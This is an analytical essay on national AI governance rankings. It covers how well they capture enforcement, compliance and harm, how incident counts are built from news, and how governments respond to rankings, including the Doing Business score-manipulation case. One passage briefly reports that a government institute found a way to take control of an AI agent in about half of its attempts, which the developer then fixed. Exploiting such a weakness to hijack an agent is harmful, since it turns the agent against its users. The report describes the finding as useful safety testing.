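A good policy has rules that fit the country's risks and a body able to enforce them. Companies and public agencies comply with its rules, and people suffer less harm than they would without the policy.

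A law that requires labels on AI-generated video, for example, fits the risks if faked video does real damage and labels would help people recognise it. Labels may not help much against fraudsters, who can ignore the law. Enforcing the law requires an agency with staff who can detect unlabelled video. An assessor could measure compliance by checking a sample of videos.

The effect on harm is the hardest to establish, because harm can grow even under a successful policy. Suppose losses from video fraud rise from 100 to 130 in a country with the law, and from 100 to 160 in similar countries without one. If losses would otherwise have grown equally, the effect of the law is

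(130 − 100) − (160 − 100) = −30

The law prevented losses of 30, even though fraud in that country still got worse. This estimate is wrong if something else also differed between the countries, for example if banks in one of them tightened their checks that year.

None of the rankings makes a comparison of this kind. The table shows how far each type of assessment gets.

| Evidence | Rules fit the risks | Able enforcer | Compliance | Less harm |
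|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public records (*Global Index for AI Safety*, AGILE, Oxford Insights) | Seldom | Mostly whether a body exists | Hardly | Incident counts and opinion surveys, which are weak evidence |
| Country experts (GIRAI, CAIDP) | Partly, through human rights topics | Budgets and oversight bodies | Some investigations and known misuse by governments | No |
| Self-assessment (ASEAN method, UNESCO) | Partly, in UNESCO's country reports | Mandates and budgets | Hardly | No |
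| Regional review (Chua and colleagues, OECD) | Partly, in discussion of each country | Weaknesses that experts describe | Individual examples | No |

Whether a policy fits a country's needs is easy to overlook, because a country gets the same credit for an AI law whatever its problems are. Chua and colleagues come closest to assessing fit when they describe Timor-Leste's more urgent needs, but this doesn't affect the country's placement.

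### More frameworks than enforcement

GIRAI, the human-rights index, has the most evidence on what happens after a government adopts a rule. Suntharanurak reports that governments in 128 of its 135 countries have made some commitment to responsible AI. The Global Center on AI Governance found that 73 countries have a national AI policy or equivalent, but only 36 have working arrangements for civil society to take part in AI governance. Of 215 recent frameworks related to AI, 164 are non-binding.

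GIRAI's implementation rate, 55% overall, varies by subject.

| Subject | Countries with a framework | Evidence of action |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and AI | 55 | 24 of those 55 |
| Children's rights and AI | 55 | 27 of those 55 |
| AI literacy | 71 | 106 countries, with or without a framework |
| Cultural and linguistic diversity | 47 | Government-led initiatives in 52 countries |

Governments act more readily where they can run a course or fund a project than where they have to restrain someone. Suntharanurak explains that many hold training sessions, seminars and AI literacy campaigns but have no independent regulator, complaints procedure or adequate enforcement powers. GIRAI counts programmes and consultations as implementation, so the rate of actual enforcement is probably well below 55%.

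The African results show the same pattern. Governments there have adopted the most frameworks on ethics and sustainability, but only 20.45% of these show implementation, compared with 65.52% of those on labour and skills. These percentages could come from as few as 9 of 44 frameworks and 19 of 29, so a few more cases could change them noticeably. But the gap is wide enough that the rate for labour and skills would probably still be higher.

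Governments also ask more of companies than of themselves. Transparency is the strongest area in GIRAI, with some kind of framework in 58% of countries, while disclosure of the government's own algorithms is the weakest, at 18%. People in a country with a high transparency score may therefore still be unable to find out whether an algorithm decided their benefit claim.

The Global Center concludes that laws, strategies and commitments are spreading faster than institutions, enforcement tools and transparency mechanisms. The figures clearly show a gap between adoption and implementation, but they are weaker evidence that the gap is growing. Showing growth would require implementation rates from both editions, and the Global Center only began to separate implementation sharply from adoption in the second. Part of the gap may be due to delay, since a government that adopted a framework in mid-2025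 had only months to act on it before the evidence period ended that September. If delay is the main cause, the next edition should find a higher implementation rate for the same frameworks.

### What AGILE calls effectiveness

The name of AGILE's fourth pillar, "AI Governance Effectiveness", suggests that it measures results. Its 17 indicators fall into four broad areas.

The data on public attitudes come from a 2024 Ipsos survey of 23,685 adults under 75 who use the internet. The survey covered 32 countries and AGILE has 40, so it left out at least eight AGILE countries. Zeng and colleagues find that awareness of AI, trust in it and optimism about it are generally lower in richer countries.

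The inclusion indicators are the share of women among AI researchers and internet use by older and poorer people. The ratio of male to female authors fell from 4.0 in 2017 to 2.2 in 2025. Gender is inferred from first names, which is unreliable for names that both men and women use.

Openness covers AI models, datasets and code that anyone can use. China has 2,014 of the influential models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and the United States has 995. On GitHub, where programmers share code, Norway accounts for 8.8% of contributions to the most popular AI projects and India for 2.2%. A few very active projects could explain Norway's larger share.

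In the last area, research, papers on AI governance rose from 10.4% of AI papers in 2020 to 14.4% in 2025. More than half of them came from the United States and China.

These indicators measure worthwhile things, but they would look much the same under good and bad AI policy. If a country repealed all its AI rules tomorrow, its researchers would still publish papers, perhaps more than before, and its companies would still release models. The proportion of women in the field and the number of pensioners online would hardly change.

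Some indicators could even move in the wrong direction. A regulator that exposes a biased hiring system may reduce public trust in AI, which would lower its country's score even though the regulator did its job. Open models let outside researchers check for faults, but they also let criminals remove safeguards, so an assessor concerned about misuse might reasonably subtract points for them. "Social acceptance and participation" would be a more accurate name for the pillar.

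### Public opinion in Southeast Asia

Trust might still be useful evidence if people became more confident as policy improved. *AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia* (Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several indices with the 2021 World Risk Poll, for which Gallup interviewed more than 125,000 people in 121 countries. The poll asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. In Southeast Asia, 33% expected it to help and 27% expected harm. Worldwide, 39% expected it to help.

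Across all countries, optimism was higher where index scores were higher. The link was stronger for skills, infrastructure and the ability to carry out policy than for governance frameworks. Roupakia and colleagues infer that people respond more to visible capability than to written policy.

That is plausible, but the Southeast Asian results don't support it very well.

| Country | Public expectation, 2021 | GIRAI score, 2024 | Oxford Insights score, 2023 |
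|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 50% expected AI to help | 34.3 | 54.5 |
| Thailand | 49% expected AI to help | 23.9 | 63.0 |
| Singapore | 48% expected AI to help | 53.8 | 82.0 |
| Malaysia | More expected harm than help | 28.5 | 68.7 |
| Indonesia | More expected harm than help | 13.8 | 61.0 |
| Cambodia | More expected harm than help | 11.3 | 31.9 |

Malaysia scored higher than Thailand on both indices, yet its people were more pessimistic. Vietnam had the most optimistic public of the six countries but the second-lowest Oxford score. The poll predates the index scores by two or three years, so policies adopted in between can't have affected the answers.

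Education is a likely alternative explanation. In Southeast Asia, 53% of people with higher education expected AI to help, compared with 26% of those with only primary schooling. Countries with more graduates also tend to have better infrastructure and more capable ministries, so optimism and capacity would rise together even if the government's AI policy had no effect on public opinion.

In the World Risk Poll, people were more optimistic about AI in countries with better infrastructure, which are mostly richer, but AGILE's Ipsos data show less optimism in richer countries. Ipsos surveyed internet users in fewer countries, after generative AI had become popular, and asked about AI products. By 2025, about 80% of Ipsos respondents in Indonesia and Thailand thought such products had more benefits than drawbacks, though Indonesians had been pessimistic in the 2021 World Risk Poll. An assessor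 who includes public opinion can therefore raise or lower rich countries' scores through the survey they choose.

Public opinion is more useful for judging whether policy addresses what worries people. In Southeast Asia, 43% of survey respondents were "very worried" about theft of their personal data, about twice the world average of 21%. Privacy and digital security are also among the most common subjects of recorded AI incidents in the region, and many of the privacy cases involve facial recognition.

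Roupakia and colleagues then scored the AI policies of eight countries, and ASEAN's own guidance, on eight subjects as they stood in March 2025. The policies did fairly well on human-centred principles and transparency, but were weakest on subjects close to the public's greatest concerns. Neither the countries nor ASEAN explicitly banned high-risk uses such as mass surveillance and social scoring, although all the ASEAN governments had adopted UNESCO's recommendation, which calls for such a ban. Most countries had data protection laws, but few required a privacy assessment before an automated decision, and in some the main oversight rules did not cover public agencies.

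Worry still isn't a measure of risk. Concern about data was also high in Singapore, which has the best governance scores in the region. Roupakia and colleagues suggest that visible regulation may make people more aware of the danger.

### When more incidents mean a lower score

Incident counts look more like evidence of harm than opinion surveys do. The *Global Index for AI Safety* uses them for half of its governance environment pillar, or about a twelfth of the total score if all weights are equal. It explains that a lower score on this pillar means "more exposed safety issues and more governance pressure". On that reading, a low score describes a country's situation and is not a criticism of its policy. But it still lowers the country's total, which also includes points for laws and institutions.

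The number of reported incidents depends on three things:

reported incidents = uses of AI × harm per use × share of harm that gets reported

Suppose two countries each use AI a million times. In the first, one use in 10,000 causes harm and the press reports 40% of cases, which gives 40 reports from 100 incidents. In the second, three uses in 10,000 cause harm and the press reports 5%, which gives 15 reports from 300 incidents. A ranking that counts press reports would score the second country better, although it had three times as many incidents. If the first country then doubled its use of AI and nothing else changed, its count of reports would rise to 80.

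Safety policy mainly aims to reduce harm per use, but it can also affect how many incidents are reported. A law that makes companies disclose incidents, as Malaysia has proposed, could raise that number and lower the country's score even as oversight improved.

Both of Zeng's indices take their data from the OECD's monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models pick out events in which AI caused harm (incidents) or could plausibly have done so (hazards), then use three leading articles to fill in details such as the type of harm and the country where it happened. The system combines similar events to avoid counting them twice.

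This process has several consequences for a ranking:

- Harm that no news outlet covers is missing. OECD's *AI Incidents* describes cases in the media and academic work as probably a small subset of the total, because many are never made public.
- The monitor draws on "reputable international news outlets". Harm reported only by a local radio station or in a less widely spoken language is probably less likely to appear.
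- The system adds articles to an event for only four days, and may treat later coverage as a new event. A long scandal could therefore count more than once.
- The country is where the event happened. A foreign company's chatbot can lower the score of the country whose residents it harmed.

The OECD does not verify the news reports and warns of errors and omissions. It wants to add submissions from the public, court rulings and regulators' decisions. These would be better evidence than news stories, but they would add the most cases in countries with active courts and regulators, which could make those countries look worse.

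Incident counts can also change more because of a new counting method than because of a change in actual incidents. In November 2024, the OECD replaced the older machine-learning classifier in its AI incident monitor. The *Global Index for AI Safety*, whose data end in October 2024, gives 7,979 incidents for that year, or at least 22 a day. Under the newer method, the monitor recorded 435 in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*. If that average is monthly, it comes to about 11 a day. AI use grew substantially over this period, so the fall is much more likely to reflect stricter classification than safer AI. A different tracker, the AI Incident Database, has only 362 incidents for all of 2025.

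Much of the earlier rise in incidents could simply reflect more news about AI. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk on the OECD's monitor, reports that incidents have increased in number but stayed a stable share of all the AI-related events the monitor detects. Dividing a country's incidents by its volume of AI news would be fairer than using the raw count, though it would still not give the rate of harm per use. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* takes a similarly cautious approach by examining how shares of coverage move between 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and health.

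### Two safety institutes with the same mark

The *Global Index for AI Safety* credited the United States and the United Kingdom for their AI safety institutes, although the institutes already differed greatly in size. The British government committed £100 million to the team that became its institute, which had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024.

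A week after the index came out in February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on risks such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime, and not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new centre kept the job of testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but also had to assess foreign AI systems and guard against what the Commerce Department considered burdensome regulation abroad.

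Neither change would alter a country's mark for having an institution. Whether policy got worse depends on how one defines safety. Chua and colleagues include fairness in their definition, and by that definition the British institute narrowed its work. An assessor interested only in catastrophic misuse might think it had improved.

Access to AI systems is better evidence of what the institutes can do. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test major models before and after release, and later that year it and its British counterpart jointly tested models from both companies. These agreements were voluntary, but the cooperation continued after the institutes were renamed. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the American centre had found a way to take control of ChatGPT Agent, a system that uses a computer on the user's behalf. The attack worked about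 half the time, and OpenAI fixed the weakness within one business day.

That is much better evidence that an institute is useful than the fact that it exists, because someone found a specific danger and removed it. An index could record how many models each institute tested before release, whether it had the legal right to test them, and how many faults developers then fixed. Some of this work is secret, so the published record would be incomplete, but it would still distinguish these two bodies from Argentina's crime-prediction unit.

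### Laws that start late

Laws can also change after a country has earned its points. AGILE gives EU members full marks for the AI Act, although most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were not due to apply until August 2026.

On 7 May 2026, the EU's member governments and Parliament provisionally agreed to move that deadline to December 2027, according to the *AI Governance Handbook*. Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* lists a 2026 amendment to the act as a binding instrument, so the change appears to have become law. Someone turned down for a job by an AI system would have to wait 16 months longer for the protection, but their country's AGILE score would stay at 100.

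A delay is not necessarily bad policy. Companies may need technical standards before they can comply, and authorities need time to hire inspectors. But limited enforcement capacity is also a problem. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), published in October, describes criticism of the European Commission for enforcing the act too slowly and with too few resources. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the Commission would keep enforcing its rules.

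National authorities are also responsible for much of the enforcement. Member states had to designate them by August 2025, and many missed the deadline. People have a better chance of redress in a country with a working authority, but AGILE's mark for the law doesn't reflect whether a country has one.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which had half marks in AGILE, took effect on 22 January 2026. Under AGILE's rules, that would raise the act's mark to 100 and the country's total by about 0.6 of a point. Yet the government had announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year, to give companies time to adapt. The largest possible fine, 30 million won (roughly $20,000), would mean little to a big AI company.

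A more useful scale would withhold some points until there is evidence that a law is being used. For example, a law might earn 60 points for being in force, another 20 once its main duties apply, and the last 20 once the regulator has opened cases. But a law that everyone obeys needs few cases, so the assessor would also have to look at inspections and compliance.

### Do documents come first?

Defenders of these indices can reply that policy needs documents and institutions before it can work. A regulator needs a law before it can fine a company, and an institute needs staff before it can test a model. Outcomes also take years to appear, and governments need feedback sooner. Stanford HAI finds that national AI strategies are spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago. For those countries, a first strategy may be the only observable progress so far.

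The reply is strongest for binding rules and weakest for general strategies. GIRAI's figures for AI literacy allow a rough test. They list 71 countries with a framework on the subject and 106 with some activity. Even if all 71 were active, at least 35 of the other 64 countries (55%) were active without a framework. Governments evidently don't need a policy document before they teach people about AI, so giving credit for one may miss much of what they do.

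The example of teaching favours this objection because teaching requires no legal power. Enforcement usually requires it, but the power can come from an older law, as it did when Canada's privacy commissioner investigated AI companies.

No study seems to have compared countries' index scores with later enforcement or harm. Roupakia and colleagues report some of the closest available evidence, but the outcome in their correlations is public optimism, which they measured before the scores. GIRAI's two editions would allow a better test. A researcher could match countries that had a binding framework on children's rights in 2023 with similar countries that had none, then compare how many in each group had a working complaints procedure or had penalised a company by 2025. A large difference would justify giving points for the framework, at least as an early sign of enforcement. If the two groups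 looked alike, it would be better to give points only once a country has a working complaints procedure.

### Countries that import their AI

Many of the criteria suit countries whose companies build the most advanced AI. It makes sense for a public institute in the United States or the United Kingdom to test models before release. In Laos or Peru, a similar institute would probably struggle to recruit staff or gain access to foreign models, and the money might do more good in a data protection authority. Giving every country the same points for an institute encourages countries like Laos and Peru to set one up anyway.

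Countries without frontier developers face risks of their own. Suntharanurak points to the workers who label data and moderate content for AI companies, often for low pay and under close monitoring. Only 39 of GIRAI's 135 countries have a framework that protects workers from the effects of AI, while 72 have one on retraining. Data centres also use water and electricity. About 27% of countries have a framework on AI's environmental effects, but 83% of these frameworks are non-binding, so perhaps six countries have binding rules. For a country that supplies labour or hosts data centres, these subjects may matter more than attendance at safety summits.

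Southeast Asia has more than 1,000 languages, many with little data for training AI, so a system that is safe in English may fail in Khmer or Lao. A government in the region can't retrain an American company's model, but it can refuse to buy a system for its hospitals until someone has tested it in the language patients speak. The indices seldom include procurement rules of this kind.

There are also good arguments against separate standards. People in Laos have the same claim to an explanation or a remedy as people in France, and a lower standard could excuse a government that neglects them. Some dangers cross borders, so even a country with no AI industry has reason to prepare for an AI-assisted cyberattack.

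An index could avoid most of this conflict by separating protections from tasks. It could score every country on whether people can challenge automated decisions, whether the government discloses its own algorithms and whether a regulator can act on complaints. It would score only countries with frontier developers on oversight of model development, and only those hosting large data centres on oversight of the centres. Countries' totals would be harder to rank because they would be based on different indicators, but a government would no longer lose points for lacking an institute it does not need.

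## How governments respond to being ranked

Indicators matter more if governments change policy to score better on them. The best evidence on whether they do comes from Doing Business, a World Bank report that ranked up to 190 economies by how quick and cheap their rules made it to run a company.

### How a rank puts pressure on a government

Political scientists call such rankings global performance indicators. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, argue that these indicators influence governments by informing people whose opinions a government cares about. A ministry may already know that its procedures are slow, but once the World Bank publishes a rank, voters, investors and neighbouring governments know it too.

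Some of the pressure comes from competition between countries. King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced in 2006 that he wanted his country among the top ten in the Doing Business ranking by 2010. Investors may use a rank as a quick way to judge a country, and donors can tie funding to it. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, used some of the Doing Business indicators to help choose which countries to fund.

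Politicians also use ranks against each other. When Narendra Modi campaigned for prime minister, he blamed India's poor position on the governing Congress Party. After he took office, his government ranked India's states in the same way, and his finance minister attacked the leader of Bihar because the state came 21st.

### Evidence from Doing Business

Doshi and colleagues found 51 English-language news stories from 2016 that quoted senior officials from 26 countries on the ranking. In half of those countries, an official had publicly committed to a target rank. Indonesia's president, for example, wanted his country to rise from 109th to 40th.

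More than 50 countries had committees that used the indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, these countries made 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places, while the others made 1.2 a year and fell 13 places. Each reform moved a country with a committee up about one place, compared with half a place elsewhere, which suggests officials chose reforms for their effect on the rank. But governments that set up committees may have been keener on reform anyway, and nobody recorded when the committees started.

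A third test used the timing of the ranking. The World Bank published data for several years before it ranked every country in 2006. Doshi and colleagues followed four measures of how hard it is to start a business in 134 countries, and all four improved more after 2006 than before. After allowing for the existing trend, they found a shift in only two measures, the cost and the number of procedures. The immediate effects were small (about 5% and 2%, respectively), and the statistical evidence for them was weak.

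The clearest result comes from an experiment with 150 American investment professionals. All saw the same growth, inflation, unemployment and income figures for an unnamed country. One group was also told that the country ranked 30th in Doing Business, another that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank. All three groups then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to recommend investing there.

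| Comparison | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|
| Rank of 30 against rank of 130 | +1.13 |
| No rank against rank of 130 | +0.98 |
| Rank of 30 against no rank | +0.15 (could be chance) |

A bad rank hurt much more than a good rank helped. Real investors have far more information, so the effect on actual investment is probably smaller.

None of these tests shows that the reforms were good, and Doshi and colleagues don't claim they were. They cite a comparison of the ranks with company surveys, which found that the ranks, based on formal rules, had little to do with what companies experienced. Some companies in low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than companies in higher-ranked ones.

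### Pressure on the people who keep the score

When a ranking can affect what governments do, they have a reason to try to influence it. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) describe the best documented case in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*. These lawyers, hired by the World Bank, reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former staff.

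China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition of the World Bank's Doing Business report, and its officials complained repeatedly that the ranking did not reflect their reforms. China fell to 85th in the draft of the next edition because, although its score had risen, countries ranked near it had improved more. The Bank was then negotiating an increase in its capital, and China's future shareholding was one of the sensitive issues.

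Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked staff how China would rank if they added Hong Kong's data to China's. It would have ranked 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected that idea for political reasons. A few members of the Doing Business team then searched for items they could plausibly score differently. They changed three, including the credit for a law whose effect experts disagreed about. These changes raised China's score by nearly one point and returned it to 78th place.

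Machen and colleagues concluded that Kim's aides and Georgieva had put pressure on the team, but found no proof that Kim directly ordered improper changes. Georgieva rejected the findings about her role in a statement quoted in Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*. The investigators did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct.

In the 2020 edition of the World Bank's Doing Business report, staff raised Saudi Arabia's score so that it would overtake Jordan on a list of the most improved countries, and withheld credit for three reforms in Azerbaijan. The Bank was also selling advice to governments, including Saudi Arabia's, some of it on how to rank higher. Machen and colleagues warned that this could look like a "pay-to-play scheme".

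The altered scores could also spread to other indices. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group reports in *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* that the World Economic Forum and the Heritage Foundation used the indicators in their own indices. The economist Paul Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 edition, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that the affair justified his earlier concern that the ranks were easy to manipulate.

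The World Bank ended Doing Business in September 2021, 15 months after staff reported the irregularities internally (World Bank, 2021). No comparable evidence exists about an AI ranking, but nobody seems to have examined one in the same way. The evidence on Doing Business depended on staff speaking up and on investigators who could read internal emails to establish how the changes happened.

### What the successor changed

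The replacement is called Business Ready, and its 2025 edition covers 101 economies, according to the World Bank's *Business Ready 2025*. The World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains the main differences:

- It has no overall score. The Bank sorts economies into five equal groups for each of three pillars and ten topics.
- Companies report their own experience in surveys, so the scores depend less on what the law says.
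- Governments can fill in the questionnaires, but the Bank uses their answers only to check those of private experts.
- The Bank keeps a record of changes to the data, and publishes the detailed data with tools for recalculating the results.

A late change like the one for China could now be traced. It would also benefit the country less, because there is no overall score to raise, although a country just below the boundary between two groups still has a reason to lobby. The surveys are expensive, so the Bank covers only about a third of the economies each year.

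The World Bank dropped the total score, but people still name a winner. Site Selection's *New World Bank 'Business Ready' Rankings Offer a More Transparent Version*, an article for companies choosing locations, puts Singapore at the top of the new rankings.

### Good AI ranks in the news

Governments and national media publicise AI ranks in much the same way. Economy Middle East reported Saudi Arabia's 11th place in the *Global Index for AI Safety* under a headline that also called it first in the region. The recognition came while Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority was taking part in a conference held alongside the Paris summit. The index covers only three other Middle Eastern countries (Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and Israel), so ranking first in the region is a modest achievement.

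Jordan News covered Jordan's 49th place in GIRAI in a similar way. *Jordan Ranks Second Regionally and 49th Globally in the Responsible AI Index* leads with the overall rank, then gives Jordan's best result, 20th for labour and skills. Further down, it reports that Jordan ranked lower on trust and safety (61st), the part of the index closest to AI safety, and on ethics and sustainability (74th).

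Doing Business received about 65% of the media mentions that Doshi and colleagues counted for it and seven similar indices. No AI index dominates its field in this way. A government that does poorly in one AI ranking can often publicise a better result from another, which probably weakens the pressure from any single index.

Reformers can also use a poor rank to argue for change. *What is the "Government AI Readiness Index"?*, published by the Philippine Institute for Development Studies (PIDS), describes how the state think tank cited the country's 65th place in 2023 when arguing for faster broadband, more data centres, stronger cybersecurity and more training in AI. Doshi and colleagues would expect reformers to use a ranking this way, but the example does not show that the government acted on the advice.

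### Uzbekistan's target

Uzbekistan is the clearest example of a country making an AI rank official policy. The Government of Uzbekistan's *Presidential Decree "Approval of the Strategy for Artificial Intelligence Development until 2030"* sets a target of reaching the top 50 of the Oxford Insights index by 2030. In August 2026, President Shavkat Mirziyoyev heard that the country had risen 25 places to 62nd, according to the President of Uzbekistan's *Priority tasks defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2026).

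At the same briefing, officials proposed spending $70 million on computing, on top of the $24 million already invested. Xinhua's *Uzbekistan aims to rank among top 50 countries in AI readiness* (2026) links the proposal to the country's targets, which include a top-50 ranking and $1.5 billion of AI software and services. But the existing machines had reached 90% use within a month, so there was good reason to buy more regardless of the ranking.

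Uzbekistan rose 17 places in the 2024 edition and another eight in the next, when Oxford Insights changed its method. Uzbekistan's entry in the OECD's policy database presents the first gain as recognition of the country's efforts. The Tashkent Times reported that the 2024 edition also singled out Uzbekistan among the poorer countries that had newly formalised their plans for AI, so the new strategy probably accounted for part of that gain.

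Oxford Insights had been advising the Uzbek government since 2024. The Government of Uzbekistan's *Uzbekistan Advances 25 Positions in Global AI Readiness Ranking* (2026) presents the rise as following this cooperation, which included documents on ethics, procurement and the use of AI in the public sector. There is no sign that Oxford Insights altered a score, and a country that adopts new policies should gain points for them. But Oxford Insights had a conflict of interest, because it was helping a government that had set itself a target in Oxford Insights' own index. The World Bank's advisory work created the same kind of conflict.

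Apart from the case of Uzbekistan, the evidence that AI rankings change policy is limited and anecdotal. No study seems to have tested their effect the way Doshi and colleagues tested the effect of the Doing Business ranking. No government appears to have set a target rank in an index mainly about AI safety.

### Cheap points and costly ones

A government that wants a better rank will look first for the points that are easiest to earn. The table compares easy ways to satisfy common AI indicators with the harder work that would make the policy effective.

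| Indicator | Cheap way to satisfy it | Costly work behind it |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy | Publish a document | Fund the measures and report on progress |
| International participation | Sign a declaration or attend a meeting | Change domestic rules to match |
| Safety institute | Name an existing centre | Hire technical staff, gain access to models and test them |
| AI law | Pass the law | Train inspectors, investigate companies and defend penalties in court |

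The *Global Index for AI Safety* credited France for an agreement between two existing laboratories and the United Kingdom for an institute with £100 million in funding. A government that cared only about its rank would have no reason to spend the £100 million. Indicators that are easy to meet also stop affecting the ranking once every country meets them, as has happened with national strategies in AGILE.

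Measures that take little effort can still be worth taking. A published strategy or signed commitment lets journalists and opposition parties hold the government to its promise, and an announced institute may later get a proper budget. An index could encourage governments to follow through by giving a few points for announcements and most of the points for staff and completed tests.

Expensive indicators are not always about safety, however. UzDaily's *Uzbekistan Improves Its Ranking in Global Government AI Readiness Index* gives the country's scores as 80.5 for policy, 45.9 for infrastructure and 39.6 for resilience, the pillar that includes safety risks. Infrastructure carries 25% of the weight and the other two pillars 10% each. Uzbekistan could gain at most

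(100 − 80.5) × 0.10 = 1.95

more points from policy documents. Another 20 points for infrastructure would add 5 to its total, against 2 for resilience. If the government wants to reach the top 50, the index gives it a stronger reason to buy computers than to prepare for AI risks.

In August 2026, Oxford Insights invited governments to submit evidence for the index. Their submissions should help it miss fewer policies, especially in countries that publish little. The invitation will also favour governments that assign someone to the task, much as reform committees helped countries in Doing Business. Using governments' answers only as a check, as the World Bank now does, would limit that advantage.

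### Who publishes the rankings

| Publisher | Based in | Money and ties | Place of home country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng's team (*Global Index for AI Safety*, AGILE) | China | Chinese Academy of Sciences; national and Beijing city funding for the safety index | 3rd and 1st of 40 |
| Fudan University's centre | China | Support from the central and Shanghai governments | 2nd of 40 |
| Global Center on AI Governance (GIRAI) | South Africa | Canada's IDRC among its funders | Below 49th of 135 |
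| Oxford Insights | United Kingdom | Private consultancy with government clients | Near the top of 195 |
| Stanford HAI | United States | Private university | 1st for 2023 |

Zawya, a business news site, reports that two of the centres behind AGILE belong to the Academy's Institute of Automation. China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) reports that Fudan University's president described the government support for the university's centre when the centre's team released its index at a Shanghai AI conference. The team presented the results there as evidence for China's approach to AI.

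Oxford Insights lists projects for several British public bodies, Bulgaria's e-government ministry and the Kenyan government. Its 2024 report names no funders or sponsors, according to *Data Critique*, part of a web project at the University of California, Los Angeles. Stanford is in California, close to many of the companies whose activity its tool measures.

South Africa is the exception in the last column. It is not among the three highest-scoring African countries in GIRAI, so its score is at most Kenya's 39.53 points and it must rank below Jordan. Canada, whose government funds the index through IDRC, is outside the top ten.

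### Telling bias from a good result

A high rank for a publisher's home country is weak evidence of bias, because countries that are strong in AI also have the universities and consultancies that build indices. Publishers elsewhere often agree with the ranking. Stanford ranks the United States first, and so do Oxford Insights and Fudan, which are based outside it. Two of the three Chinese indices place China behind the United States.

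The choice of indicators and weights can also introduce bias, even if nobody changes a score. Fudan's team gives a quarter of the total to inclusiveness, where China comes first, partly because of its work with developing countries. There is a good case for measuring that work, but researchers tend to find their own government's priorities important, and a team in Washington or Brussels might have chosen different indicators in equally good faith.

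Outside replication could test the scoring. A second team, from another country, would score every country from the same documents and rules without seeing the first team's answers. Suppose the home team gives its own country 80 points and the outsiders give it 72, while for the other countries the averages are 52 and 50. The home team is two points more generous in general, so the extra credit for its own country is

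(80 − 72) − (52 − 50) = 6

If a gap of that size recurred across teams from several countries, it would be good evidence of home bias. Even a much smaller gap would matter in AGILE, where China leads the United States by only 0.2 points.

Repeating a ranking with the same rules can't detect a biased choice of indicators. A publisher could make such bias easier to detect by announcing its indicators and weights before collecting the data, and explaining any later change.

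Publishers should also disclose their funders, their government clients and who saw the draft ranks. The most useful disclosure would be a list of every score changed after the first complete draft, with the reason for each change. For Doing Business, such a list would have shown three changes made in China's favour after a manager had approved the report for printing. Oxford Insights could start by listing the scores it corrected in January 2026.
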